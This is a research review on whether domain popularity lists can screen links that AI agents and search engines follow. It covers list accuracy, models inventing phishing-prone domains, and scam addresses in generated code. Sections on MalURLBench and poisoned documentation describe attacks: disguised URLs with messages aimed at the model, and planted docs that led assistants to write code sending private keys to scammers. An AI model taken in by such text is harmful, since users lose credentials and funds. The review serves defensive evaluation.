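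The lists agree better on very popular websites. Of the domains in Alexa's top 1,000 but not in Majestic's or Umbrella's, 99% were in the other lists' top million. The figure was 94% for Majestic but only 26% for Umbrella, whose top 1,000 included many names used for advertising, tracking and mobile apps. With a cut-off of a million, the popularity rule would therefore usually accept a very popular website whichever list it used.

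Agreement between lists doesn't show which one is right. Ruth, Kumar and colleagues tested the lists' accuracy in *Toppling Top Lists* (2022) using request records from Cloudflare, which delivers about a fifth of the sites on the main lists and can count their visitors directly. For each list, they compared the sites that used Cloudflare with the same number of Cloudflare's busiest sites, using seven measures of traffic.

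They report the results as a Jaccard index, J, the number of sites in both sets divided by the number in either. Because the sets are the same size, each shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its sites with the other.

| List | Jaccard index | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| CrUX | 0.23–0.43 | 37–60% |
| Umbrella | 0.17–0.29 | 29–45% |
| Alexa | 0.13–0.19 | 23–32% |
| Majestic | 0.13–0.15 | 23–26% |
| SecRank | 0.08–0.11 | 15–20% |

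Tranco agreed with Cloudflare's measures better than some of the lists it combined at the time (Alexa, Umbrella and Majestic) and worse than others. The low figures don't mean the lists are wrong about every site that didn't match, since Cloudflare's own seven measures sometimes had only about 44% of their sites in common. These measures can differ because a site with many visitors may still receive few requests. CrUX was the only list that agreed with the Cloudflare measures about as well as they agreed with each other.

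The other lists also ranked many sites too high. Of the sites in Alexa's top 10,000, 70% belonged in a lower bucket by Cloudflare's count, including 27% that belonged below rank 100,000. For CrUX, the figures were 47% and 1%. Tranco's results resembled Alexa's. A strict cut-off at rank 10,000 would therefore have admitted many sites with much less traffic than their rank suggested.

Ruth's team acknowledge that Cloudflare's customers are not a random sample, and none of the ten most popular sites was a customer. The test also predates Tranco's use of CrUX and Radar, which may have made Tranco more accurate.

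### Skew by country

Where a list maker collects its data affects how it ranks different countries' sites. In their 2026 study, Le Pochat and colleagues counted lookups by country ending in their European data and compared the order with DomainTools' worldwide figures. Danish names (.dk) came 6th in the European data and 49th worldwide, and French names 13th and 37th. Brazilian names (.br) came 50th in the European data and 18th worldwide. British names also ranked lower in the European data, which may mean that no British organisations contributed to it.

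The published lists have similar geographic biases. SecRank relies on data from a Chinese resolver. According to Ruth's team, Umbrella's order matched the browsing of American Chrome users better than other lists did, but it did worse for other countries. A rank cut-off will therefore wrongly reject sites more often in some countries than in others. On a list built from European lookups, a dentist's site in Brazil would need many more local visitors than one in Denmark to reach the same rank. Raising the cut-off would admit more Brazilian sites but wouldn't remove this difference.

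### What the remedies cost

Averaging over a longer period is the best-tested way to make a list steadier. In the 2024 study, combining seven days of lookups instead of one greatly increased the overlap between consecutive lists, but improved the stability of the domains' order less. In the 2019 evaluation of Tranco, averaging over more than 30 days brought little further gain.

Tranco's 30-day window makes it slow to add new sites and drop closed ones. At the October 2018 threshold, a new site that holds rank R on one source list needs about R/11,091 days to enter the top million, which is 10 days at rank 100,000 and 28 days at rank 300,000. A site that closes stays on the list until too few of the days when it ranked well remain in the window.

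Publishing buckets instead of exact ranks also makes a list more stable. The 2024 study found that the sets of domains within buckets changed much less than individual ranks, especially near the top. But buckets do little for a rule that accepts the top million, because the same domains are in the top million whether or not the list maker publishes their order. A site at the edge of a bucket can still move into another one overnight. Buckets also hide gradual declines, since a site on Radar could fall from 510,000 to 990,000 and stay in the same bucket.

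A developer can also require 30 consecutive days on Tranco, as the security vendor described earlier does for its allowlist. The 684,292 domains that never left the list during Dong's eight-month study would pass. In the 2019 evaluation, about 10% of the list changed over 30 days, so perhaps at most 900,000 would pass. This requirement would therefore exclude between about 100,000 and 316,000 of the million domains.

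Borderline sites would be most affected, because a single missed day restarts the count. A site that was on the list on 95% of days, with independent absences, would have a 21% chance of being on it every day of a given 30-day period (0.95^30). In practice, absences probably cluster, which would raise that chance.

The delays can be compared for a site at rank 100,000 on one source list, using Tranco's 2018 threshold:

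| Version of the rule | Wait for a new site | Time a closed site stays accepted | Site sold with its traffic intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day's list, with or without buckets | 1 day | Up to 1 day | Still accepted |
| Tranco's 30-day average | 10 days | 20 days | Still accepted |
| Tranco, plus 30 consecutive days | 39 days | 20 days | Still accepted |

The last column is the most worrying for security. After a domain changes owners, old links and bookmarks may keep sending it visitors, and the links still count towards its Majestic rank. The 30 days needed for a domain to be accepted may all date from before the change. The 2026 study suggests that list makers could detect these changes by watching for sudden shifts in a domain's IP addresses. Honest sites also change addresses when they move to a new host, so this check would raise false alarms.

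A list that changes little can still include harmful domains. On 14 May 2019, Google's Safe Browsing service flagged 1,851 domains in Tranco's top million as harmful. Of these, 1,168 were on Majestic, the source list that Scheitle's team had found to change least.

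## Tests of the lists against known legitimate and malicious sites

To count the popularity rule's errors, researchers need sites that were judged legitimate or malicious without regard to rank. The largest such collection of legitimate sites comes from the security vendor that uses Tranco in its allowlist. Over six years, its customers reported domains that its firewalls had blocked by mistake, and Liu and colleagues checked how many had ever been on a popularity list.

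### Six years of mistaken blocks

A customer who disagrees with a block can file a report on the vendor's website and explain why the domain is harmless. The vendor's researchers reject the report if they find reliable, current evidence of harm, such as a phishing page. They accept it if they find no such evidence and the customer or an internet search provides evidence of a legitimate use. In unclear cases they use their judgement.

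From 2019 to 2024, customers filed 123,491 reports. The researchers accepted 121,073 of them (98%) and rejected the rest. The reports covered 113,738 registrable domains, and 97.7% of the domain names appeared in only one report. Most reports concerned websites that a detector had flagged for malicious content, and many of those sites belonged to small businesses with weak security. Attackers had broken into many of them, and the owners had cleaned them up by the time a customer complained. An accepted report therefore means that the site was legitimate, though the original block may have been correct.

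The reports came mainly from companies' security staff. Some said they could no longer send email or reach a service their business used. An agent doing office work would need to open the same kind of site, so the collection is a fair test of how often the popularity rule would block sites the agent needs.

The team looked for the registrable domains in daily copies of Alexa, Majestic, Umbrella and Quantcast from January 2019 to April 2024, or until the list closed. They counted a domain as covered if it appeared on any of the lists on even one day. Only about 38% of the domains were covered. A popularity rule using any of these lists would have blocked the other 62% every day.

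The paper also states that 49.2% of the reports concerned subdomains of a listed registrable domain. The 38% counts each registrable domain once, while the 49.2% counts every report. Weebly.com, a website builder, drew 2,125 reports about its customers' subdomains, so it adds one to the count behind the 38% and 2,125 to the count behind the 49.2%.

But repeated reports don't explain the whole gap. About 43,200 of the 113,738 domains were on a list, and there were only 9,753 more reports than domains. Even if all the extra reports had concerned listed domains, those domains would account for about 53,000 reports, or 43%. One possible reason is that the higher figure also includes domains found on CrUX, which the chart showing the 38% omits.

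The 49.2% overstates the share of errors that a popularity list could safely correct. Accepting every subdomain of weebly.com would have released the sites in those 2,125 reports, but also any that attackers had set up on the same service.

### What the vendor's allowlist removed from the sample

The 38% understates the lists' coverage of legitimate sites in general, because the vendor already allowed domains that had stayed on Alexa's list, or later Tranco's, for 30 days. Its firewalls therefore rarely blocked steadily popular sites, so customers had little reason to report them.

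Suppose the detectors wrongly flag 1,000 legitimate domains, of which 500 have been on Tranco for the past 30 days. The allowlist releases those 500, so nobody reports them. Of the other 500, 190 (38%) have appeared on some list at some time. Anyone studying the reports would find that the lists cover 38% of the domains, although they cover 690 of the original 1,000, or 69%. The real number of exempted domains is unknown, so nobody can correct the 38% this way.

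A second bias works in the opposite direction, because a site counts as covered even if it appeared on Umbrella for only one weekend in 2019. A popularity rule that checked the current list would have blocked that site on almost every other day, so on any given date the rule would have accepted fewer than 38% of the domains in the reports.

The vendor's later data show how large this second effect can be. In spring 2025 it tested a tool that searches the web for evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate, and confirmed 4,338 more mistaken blocks in two months. Six of those domains were in Tranco's top million on 1 May 2025, and none was in the top 500,000. That is 0.1%, compared with 38% when counting any appearance on four lists over five years. The vendor had already exempted steadily listed domains in both cases, so a developer can't use either figure to estimate what share of ordinary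 legitimate links a popularity rule would accept.

Samples that avoid this filter have other biases. For instance, Chiba and colleagues were looking for trustworthy sites with few visitors. They collected domains by following links from company websites, and Tranco's top million included 45.9% of the domains reached from the sites of the world's largest companies and 9.3% of those reached from Japanese companies' sites.

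### Malicious domains on the lists

The opposite error is accepting a harmful site because it ranks well. On 31 May 2018, Le Pochat and colleagues compared four popularity lists with Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist Chrome and Firefox use to warn users about dangerous pages. They counted domains flagged for malware, unwanted software, potentially harmful applications, and social engineering such as phishing. The table shows totals across these categories and, calculated from them, how common flagged domains were below rank 100,000.

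| List | Flagged in the top 100,000 | Flagged in the whole list | Flagged per 100,000 domains below rank 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 132 | 547 | 46 |
| Umbrella | 41 | 1,011 | 108 |
| Majestic | 171 | 2,162 | 221 |
| Quantcast (about 520,000 sites) | 11 | 224 | About 51 |

Even a cut-off at rank 10,000 would have let some malicious sites through. Alexa's top 10,000 included four sites flagged for social engineering, and Majestic's included one that distributed unwanted software. The Alexa sites' high ranking is surprising because Chrome and Firefox users would have had to click past a warning before Alexa's extension could count their visits.

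Flagged domains made up only 0.22% of Majestic, the worst of the four lists. But this figure doesn't show what share of harmful sites a popularity rule would stop, because it leaves out harmful sites that were not on the list. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) starts with harmful sites instead, using 1,520,050 registrable domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026. VirusTotal gathers verdicts from dozens of security scanners, and at least five had flagged each domain as malicious.

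Only 4,422 of these domains ranked in Tranco's top 500,000. A popularity rule with that cut-off would have rejected the other 99.7%, which is the strongest evidence for such a rule. Most malicious domains get too little traffic to rank. Mashood and Nabeel used records from Farsight, one of Tranco's sources, to check traffic to the domains they attributed to attackers. Among those with any recorded lookups, the median domain had 493 in total, and only 1% had more than about 91,600.

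The 99.7% figure probably makes the rule look better than it is. The sample included only domains that VirusTotal first saw in 2026. That would exclude most well-known sites that attackers broke into during those months, since VirusTotal would have recorded them years earlier. The figure also counts every domain equally. A ranked site that thousands of people visit can do more harm than hundreds of phishing domains that nobody opens, and a search engine or agent is more likely to come across it.

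Mashood and Nabeel classify all 4,422 ranked domains as legitimate sites that attackers had compromised. They used a rank of 500,000 or better as the test and did not investigate each domain. This test relies on the same assumption as the popularity rule, and they acknowledge that it may misclassify popular domains owned by attackers. The distinction matters little to a user who follows the link, because the rule would accept the domain in either case.

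The 4,422 domains amount to 0.9% of Tranco's top 500,000, about four times the share of Majestic that Safe Browsing flagged in 2018. The difference doesn't show that the lists have become more dangerous, because the Tranco figure is based on five months of detections by many scanners and the Majestic figure on a single blocklist on one day.

Some researchers who use popularity lists as a source of harmless domains now remove suspicious entries first. For example, *MANTIS* (2025) trained and tested its detector using domains that had stayed on Alexa's or Umbrella's daily list for 30 days, excluding any that VirusTotal marked as malicious. It required 30 days because attackers tend to use a domain briefly, so its popularity should last only a few days. The additional VirusTotal check suggests that 30 days on a list is not enough to prove a domain harmless.

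### What a longer list lets in

A developer could reduce false rejects by raising the cut-off. In 2018, moving it from 100,000 to a million would have made the accepted list ten times longer, while the number of domains flagged as harmful would have risen about fourfold on Alexa, thirteenfold on Majestic and twenty-fivefold on Umbrella. Domains outside the top 100,000 were therefore more likely to be flagged than those inside it on Majestic and Umbrella, but less likely on Alexa.

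In the vendor's 2025 test, the tool found search results for 9,462 flagged names but no trustworthy evidence that they were legitimate. Of these, 100 were in Tranco's top million, with 38 in the top 500,000 and 62 in the lower half. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 100 were malicious but could not determine whether the rest were.

Going beyond the top million sites would require a longer list, such as CrUX. Liu and colleagues looked up the best CrUX rank that each wrongly blocked registrable domain achieved between 2019 and 2024. About half never reached the top five million. A rule that accepted the top five million sites would therefore still have rejected about half of the domains in the vendor's reports, even if every domain had always held its best rank.

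Liu's team argue that lists of five or ten million domains would let through an unacceptable number of malicious ones, but they did not count them. If flagged domains were as common between ranks one million and five million as they were in the lower part of Umbrella in the 2018 figures, extending a list from one million to five million would add about 4,300 of them. At Majestic's rate, it would add about 8,800.

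Malicious entries matter most to a vendor that uses the list as an allowlist, because they can suppress a correct alarm. A developer who would otherwise accept every link is no worse off using a list with a few thousand malicious entries, as long as nobody treats a listing as proof of safety. That developer needs to know how many of the links an agent encounters are unlisted, and how many are harmful.

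### How popular the sites cited by AI search are

The best available evidence on this comes from AI search engines, which search the web and write answers with links to their sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six of these engines and to ordinary Google and Bing search. Most queries were topics trending in the United States in summer 2025 or related questions. They then looked up the cited domains in the Tranco ranking.

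| Engine | Median Tranco rank | Mean Tranco rank | Cited domains found on Tranco |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 40,442 | 57% |
| Google | 746 | 41,428 | 51% |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 48,208 | 50% |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 43,119 | 50% |
| Bing | 2,412 | 48,125 | 54% |
| Grok | 2,507 | 42,847 | 45% |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 64,121 | 54% |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 69,054 | 47% |

ChatGPT's sources were slightly more popular than Google's, while Gemini's and Copilot's were clearly less popular. The mean ranks are much higher than the medians because a minority of sources have ranks in the hundreds of thousands. These ranks exclude domains that Tranco doesn't list, which were about half of the total for every engine.

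The popularity rule may block fewer than half of the links, because a few well-known domains receive a large share of the citations, while many obscure ones receive only one or two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) documents this pattern for several AI search engines. For example, 60 of 100 links might lead to ten popular domains and the other 40 to 40 different small sites. If 20 of the small sites are unlisted, the rule blocks 20% of the links, although 40% of the domains (20 of 50) are unlisted.

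Three other studies give figures closer to what an agent would experience. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) used 4,706 queries on subjects such as politics, science and shopping. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran more than 11,000 queries from locations around the world and compared the results with Umbrella's list. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used Tranco to compare Google's ordinary results with the AI Overview summaries shown above them and with its chatbot, Gemini.

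| Study and list | Source of the links | Outside the top 1,000 | Outside the top million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues, Tranco | Ordinary Google results | 62% | 11% |
| | AI Overviews | 66% | 15% |
| | GPT-4o with a search tool | 65% | 19% |
| Aral and colleagues, Umbrella | Ordinary Google results | Not given | 21.2% |
| | AI Overviews | Not given | 23.3% |
| Grossman and colleagues, Tranco | Ordinary Google results | 62.2% | Not given |
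| | AI Overviews | 63.5% | Not given |
| | Gemini | 72.1% | Not given |

A cut-off of 1,000 would block most links from every engine, and a cut-off of a million would block between about a tenth and a quarter of them. The shares of links outside Umbrella are higher than those outside Tranco, perhaps because many of Umbrella's places go to domain names that devices look up in the background. The queries also differed, so the choice of list may not explain the whole gap.

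The difference is larger for the source that an engine puts first. In Grossman's study, the first result in ordinary Google search came from Tranco's top 1,000 domains 52.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. A rule that allowed only the top 1,000 domains would therefore block an agent from opening Gemini's first source about two-thirds of the time.

Gemini links to less popular sites partly because some popular publishers block it. Grossman's team found 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, CNN and the BBC, that Gemini never cited although Google search and AI Overviews often did. All of them block Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. If other large publishers block it too, more of Gemini's links will lead to lower-ranked sites, regardless of those sites' quality.

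The studies' findings conflict on whether AI Overviews favour popular sites. Aral's team conclude that AI Overviews link to sites outside the top million significantly less often than ordinary search does. But the overall figures in their supplement show the opposite, with 23.3% outside the list for AI Overviews and 21.2% for ordinary search, and so do the results of the two studies that used Tranco.

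Both of Aral's results can be true because the team based their conclusion on the average share per query. Suppose one AI Overview cites two sources, both listed, and another cites 18, of which six are unlisted. The average unlisted share is 17%, but 30% of all the links are unlisted. Kirsten's team found that the number of sources in AI Overviews varies this much, from almost none for simple factual questions to more than 30 for some open-ended ones, while ordinary search nearly always returned ten. The overall figure is the relevant one for a developer because an agent has to check each link.

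Less popular sources were not clearly more dangerous. Zhang's team checked all the cited domains on VirusTotal and counted a domain as malicious if at least two of its 97 security vendors had flagged it. They found 439 malicious domains out of 125,555, which the paper reports as 0.36%. The rate was highest for Bing's ordinary results, at 0.42%, and lowest for Google's and Perplexity's, at 0.23%. Copilot and Gemini, which had the least popular sources, fell between them at 0.34% and 0.26%. Grossman's team likewise found that AI Overviews and Gemini were not significantly more likely than ordinary search to cite sites with security threats.

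A threshold of two vendors probably includes some false alarms. The security vendor's customers often disputed blocks because only one to three VirusTotal scanners had flagged the domain. Liu's team note that the field has no agreed threshold; Mashood and Nabeel required five vendors.

### How many blocks would be correct

By these figures, a rule that accepts only domains in Umbrella's top million would block about 233 of every 1,000 links from Google's AI Overviews. If 0.36% of the links are malicious and every malicious domain is missing from the list, which is the best case for the rule, only 3.6 of those 233 blocks would be correct. More than 98% would be false rejects, and the rule would block about 64 legitimate links for each malicious one.

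This illustrative calculation combines two datasets. The 233 comes from Aral's study of AI Overviews, while the 0.36% comes from Zhang's study of eight search engines and is a share of distinct domains, not links. The calculation also assumes that all the malicious domains are unlisted, which is untested for this sample. Using Tranco instead of Umbrella would help somewhat. With Kirsten's figure of 15% for AI Overviews, the rule would block 150 links, 2.4% of them correctly.

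A blocklist would work better than a popularity list against the malicious domains counted here. Zhang's team could identify them only because security vendors had already flagged them, so a developer with the same data could block them without blocking other links. Even a short blocklist would have helped, since the most frequent tenth of the malicious domains, about 44 domains, accounted for 59% of all malicious-domain appearances in the results.

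The popularity rule would be more useful against harmful domains that no vendor has flagged yet, but these studies cannot count them. If there were nine such domains for every flagged one, and none was on the list, 36 of the 233 blocks would be correct, or about 15%. The calculation also omits links to harmless sites other than the one the user wanted, which VirusTotal is not meant to flag.

The result could be different for links that don't come from a search engine, since search engines try to keep spam and malware out of their results. An agent following links on a hostile page might encounter far more harmful ones. If the rule still rejected 23% of legitimate links and caught every harmful one, harmful links would have to make up about 19% of all links for half of the rejected links to be harmful.

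## Audits of the addresses models give: invented, look-alike and fraudulent domains

Links that a model writes from memory haven't passed through a search engine's spam filters, and some lead to domains that don't exist. An unregistered domain is harmless until somebody buys it, after which anyone who follows the model's link reaches the buyer's site. A phantom domain is a domain name that a model invents and that an attacker could register or has already registered.

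### Domains that models invent

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes an early test by the security company Netcraft. Its staff asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, for instance by saying they had lost a bookmark. The models named 131 hosts on 97 registrable domains. The brands owned 64 of these domains, 28 were unregistered, inactive or parked (showing only a placeholder page), and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

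The brands therefore didn't own 33 of the 97 domains (34%). This breakdown counts each domain once, however often the model gave it, so it doesn't show that the model was right two-thirds of the time, as Rashid writes. Suppose 100 people ask for a bank's login page, and the model gives 90 of them the right domain and each of the other ten a different made-up one. Only 10% of the answers would be wrong, even though ten of the 11 domains would be.

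In 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger test covering 913 brands. An AI agent researched each brand's products and online services and wrote 685,339 prompts in total. Two small, cheap models, released in April and June 2025, answered the prompts at three temperatures (settings that control how random the word choice is) and produced 2.1 million different addresses.

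DNS lookups failed to find the domain name in 809,455 of these addresses, or 37%. The rate was 45% for one model and 28% for the other. It peaked at 43% at the highest temperature and was still 35% at the lowest, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Names that a model produces at a low temperature are the most valuable to an attacker, because real users are more likely to receive them.

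Security systems had already flagged another 13,229 addresses (0.61%) as malicious, two-thirds of them for malware. These addresses existed, so the models may have learned some of them from training data.

The percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Unit 42 wrote the prompts to make models invent addresses. The agent exploited known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, which few customers would need. Palo Alto Networks also sells products that protect against the threat.

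Unit 42's estimate of about 250,000 phantom domains seems inconsistent with its other figures. It reports that only 10.8% of the failed addresses, about 87,630, had an unregistered registrable domain. Even if each of these addresses had a different domain, they would account for only about 87,630 phantom domains. Unit 42 attributes the other failures to invented subdomains and paths on registered domains, which nobody else could buy.

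The path category is puzzling, since an invented path on a working domain produces an error page from the site, not a DNS failure. Unit 42 may have sorted the addresses by their form and only then checked whether each registrable domain was taken. If so, the 250,000 figure could be right and the 10.8% figure misleading.

### Attackers who registered the same names

Unit 42 put the unregistered names on a watchlist and waited for someone to buy them. It says it predicted the use of such domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them, but the shortest gap among the cases it describes is 23 days.

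| Domain, with the brand name removed | Whose customers it targeted | Time from the models' answer to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days |
| […]post-app.com | A postal service | 51 days |
| […]-login.com | A betting company | 45 days |
| […]-es.org | A rival betting company | 40 days |
| […]empresas.com | A regional European bank | 35 days (a re-registration) |
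| […]business.com | A bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier |

In the marketplace case, the models produced 13 addresses on one domain on 8 March 2026, some at the lowest temperature. An attacker registered the domain on 31 March and put up a copy of the marketplace. The site collected card details, and its operator could pass on victims' one-time passwords by hand. A project folder left in the attacker's files showed that an AI coding assistant had helped build the site.

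These cases show that models and criminals can arrive at the same names, but not that the criminals got the names from a model or that a chatbot sent anyone to the sites. A bank's name followed by "business" is an obvious choice for a fraudster. Unit 42 argues that the models can't have learned the names in training, because both models came out before attackers registered the domains. But an attacker registered the Emirati bank's domain on 1 April 2025, before the June model came out.

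Unit 42 also doesn't report how many of the names on its watchlist have been bought by attackers. Six cases out of 250,000 would be a tiny share, but the monitoring had run for only a few months.

### How the popularity rule treats invented addresses

The popularity rule works well against a newly registered phantom domain. The fake marketplace went online the day its domain was registered, when no blocklist was likely to include it. But it would have had no rank, since Tranco's 30-day average usually keeps new sites out for days or weeks.

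A re-registered domain, such as the European bank's, could still have a rank left over from its previous owner. Models could also cause a phantom domain to be ranked before anyone buys it. If a widely used assistant kept sending agents to the same phantom domain, their failed lookups might be enough to put it on Umbrella's list, which doesn't require a domain to work.

The rule gives small institutions almost no help. Rashid reports that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands in Netcraft's test, and suggests this is because they appear less often in training data. Many of them are probably missing from popularity lists too. Suppose a model gives the right domain for a small bank in 60 of 100 answers, and the bank isn't listed. The rule blocks all 100 answers, including the 60 correct ones. If the bank were listed, the rule would accept those 60 and block most of the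 invented domains. The rule therefore helps most with famous brands, whose domains models get wrong less often.

A domain popularity check always passes an invented page on a listed domain. In *New Study*, Law (2025) reports that the marketing-software company Ahrefs checked whether 16 million addresses cited by six AI assistants led to missing pages. ChatGPT had the highest rate, with 2.38% of its cited addresses leading to a missing page, compared with 0.84% for top results in Google Search. Among the ChatGPT links that people clicked, the rate was 1.01%. Search Engine Journal gives lower rates for the other assistants, from 0.58% for Claude down to 0.12% for Mistral.

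Some of these pages had probably existed once and moved. A missing page usually only wastes the user's time, because the site's owner controls what appears there. But on a hosting service where any customer can claim an unused name, an attacker could create the page the model invented, and the rule would accept it.

### Misspellings and added words

Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of a known domain to catch its visitors. Typical misspellings leave out a letter, double one, swap two adjacent letters or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Other look-alikes keep the brand name and add a word, such as "login" or "business". These work without a typing error because they look like addresses the company might use.

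The domains that models invent seem to follow the added-word pattern, since five of the six domains in Unit 42's cases consist of a name plus a word or a country code. A misspelled domain can still reach users through live search. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a Microsoft Copilot answer whose first link was a phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo. The page's registrable domain was "wellfargoss" under .com, while the bank's real domain is wellsfargo.com.

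A low or missing rank is weak evidence of fraud by itself, since most unlisted sites are harmless. It is more suspicious when the domain name resembles a very popular one. If millions of people use a bank's domain and a near-copy has no rank, the copy is unlikely to host the bank's login page.

Software can measure the resemblance by edit distance, the number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into the other. Turning "wellsfargo" into "wellfargoss" takes three edits, removing the "s" in the middle and adding two at the end. A limit of two edits would miss this domain, but a limit of three would match many unrelated short names. To catch domains that add words to a brand name, the software also has to look for the whole brand name inside longer names.

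An example with partly invented numbers shows how much the combination could help. Suppose an agent encounters 10,000 links, of which 1,500 are unlisted and 28 are malicious (the rate Netcraft found in 2026), and that all 28 malicious links are unlisted. The popularity rule blocks the 1,500 unlisted links, and 1.9% of them are malicious.

Now suppose that 21 of the 28 malicious domains resemble a famous name, as do 1% of the legitimate unlisted domains, or about 15. A rule that blocks only unlisted look-alikes would block 36 links, of which 21 (58%) are malicious, and miss the other seven malicious links. Both shares are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them.

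Companies register names like these themselves, for new products or to keep fraudsters from using them. Unit 42 therefore compared each domain's registration details with the brand's usual ones before deciding that it was malicious. The combined rule is weakest for small brands. If a credit union's own domain isn't on the list, the software has no popular name to compare the fake with.

### Famous names elsewhere in the address

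An attacker who owns an obscure domain can put a famous name before or after it in a web address. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this. They took real malicious domains and changed only the subdomain, path or parameters. Some of the resulting addresses imitated a known site, in the style of `www.google.com.www.example.com`, which belongs to the owner of example.com. Others contained a message to the model, such as "this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service".

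The benchmark contains 61,845 such addresses in ten scenarios, including parcel tracking, job search and weather information. The team asked 12 models to decide whether to accept links from a sample. The instructions warned of possible attacks, but the models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses. They accepted addresses containing messages to the model more often (71.5%) than addresses imitating known sites (60.9%).

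The lower rates would have been even lower without tuning by the researchers. When a model resisted the attacks in a scenario, the researchers had another model rewrite those attacks for up to ten rounds and kept the most successful versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest final rate, accepted only about 14% of the original addresses on average.

Most of the models were also old by 2026. One of the newer ones, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from September 2025, accepted about 85%.

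These rates count only malicious addresses, so a model that accepted every link would score 100% even if the disguises had no effect on it. But in a small trial with Llama 3 8B, disguises raised acceptance from 15–20% to 60–75%.

These disguises don't affect the popularity rule as long as the software extracts the registrable domain correctly, because it then looks up example.com whatever comes before or after it. A program that only searched the address for "google.com" would accept the imitation above. The rule could still accept some of the benchmark's addresses, because one of the benchmark's seven categories consists of hacked legitimate websites, some of which may be popular.

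Kong's team also trained a small model to filter addresses, using only 280 labelled examples. In scenarios it had not been trained on, it reduced acceptance of malicious addresses by 81 percentage points on average. It did much worse in two of them, accepting 61% of malicious addresses in music recommendation and 70% in weather information.

### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024 a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy a cryptocurrency on the trading site pump.fun, which has no official interface for programs. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the user's private key, which gives full control of a wallet, to a fraudulent service on a domain called "solanaapis". Within 30 minutes the thieves took about $2,500.

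*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attackers had spread documentation for the fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other platforms. The documentation's wording closely matched the user's request. Rashid reports that at least five other people copied the malicious code into their own public projects.

Chen's team treat the case as a sign that models learn scam addresses from training data. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same code to ChatGPT's search function. If so, the model may have found the address online.

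Chen's team tested how often models produce such addresses without searching. They started with 28,570 pages from two databases of known scams and used language models to turn the pages' text into programming requests. Four models released in 2024 wrote code for these requests, and three commercial detectors checked every address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one detector flagged as malicious.

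The rate for everyday programming is probably much lower, because the researchers told the models that wrote the requests to steer other models towards a particular scam page, and some requests named the scam site.

They then selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious code and gave them to seven models released in 2025. This stress test used only the hardest cases, so it doesn't measure a normal failure rate either.

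| Model | Malicious code, share of all requests | Requests blocked by a content filter | Malicious code, share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

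Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. When it did write code, it was about as likely as GPT-5 to include a malicious address.

Asking a model to check its own links helped only partly. When the team gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to verify the safety of every address, its rate fell from 50% to 29%. They recommend running each address through an outside detector before the user sees the code. All the malicious addresses they counted would fail such a check, since the detectors identified them in the first place. A single blocklist would catch fewer. When the requests didn't mention a scam site, the seven models produced 1,853 malicious domains, and 1,105 of them were missing from the two databases the team had started with.

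It is uncertain how many of these domains the popularity rule would stop. All four of the 2024 models, from three companies, reproduced 2,029 of the same malicious domains, so those names must have been fairly visible on the web, though not necessarily visited by many people. A campaign of planted links could raise a domain on Majestic's list, but links from a few large platforms would count for little.

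The rule would also reject some legitimate addresses in code. A name that only programs contact, such as api.example.com, won't appear in CrUX, even if the company's website is well known. To check addresses in code, a developer would have to use the parent domain's rank or a list based on DNS lookups.

### Fraudulent sites found through search

Luo's team studied seven AI search engines, among them ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. They picked 100 sites that had been reported as malicious and had GPT-4o extract five keywords from each. They then searched for the keywords, both as a list and as a natural-language question. Of the responses, 47% included at least one malicious link, and 34% cited one in the answer itself. Questions were generally safer than keyword lists. With ChatGPT Search, 39 out of 100 responses to lists were free of malicious links, compared with 60 out of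 100 responses to questions.

These rates are high because every query came from the text of a malicious site. In a further test with 40 queries, Google and Bing returned malicious links more often than any of the AI engines. The comparison may favour the AI engines, since the team had already reported the malicious addresses to the companies behind those engines.

The popularity rule would probably have done well on this sample, partly because of how the sample was selected. Luo's team excluded pages that attackers had created on otherwise harmless domains, as well as links to cloud storage and link shorteners. Those are the pages most likely to share a domain with a popular site.

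They also built a website for a fictional cryptocurrency platform, with documentation that told programmers to send their secret keys to it. They did nothing to raise its position in search results. Perplexity copied the code from this documentation without a warning, whichever of eight underlying models it used. The site was new and had no real users, so the popularity rule would almost certainly have blocked it.

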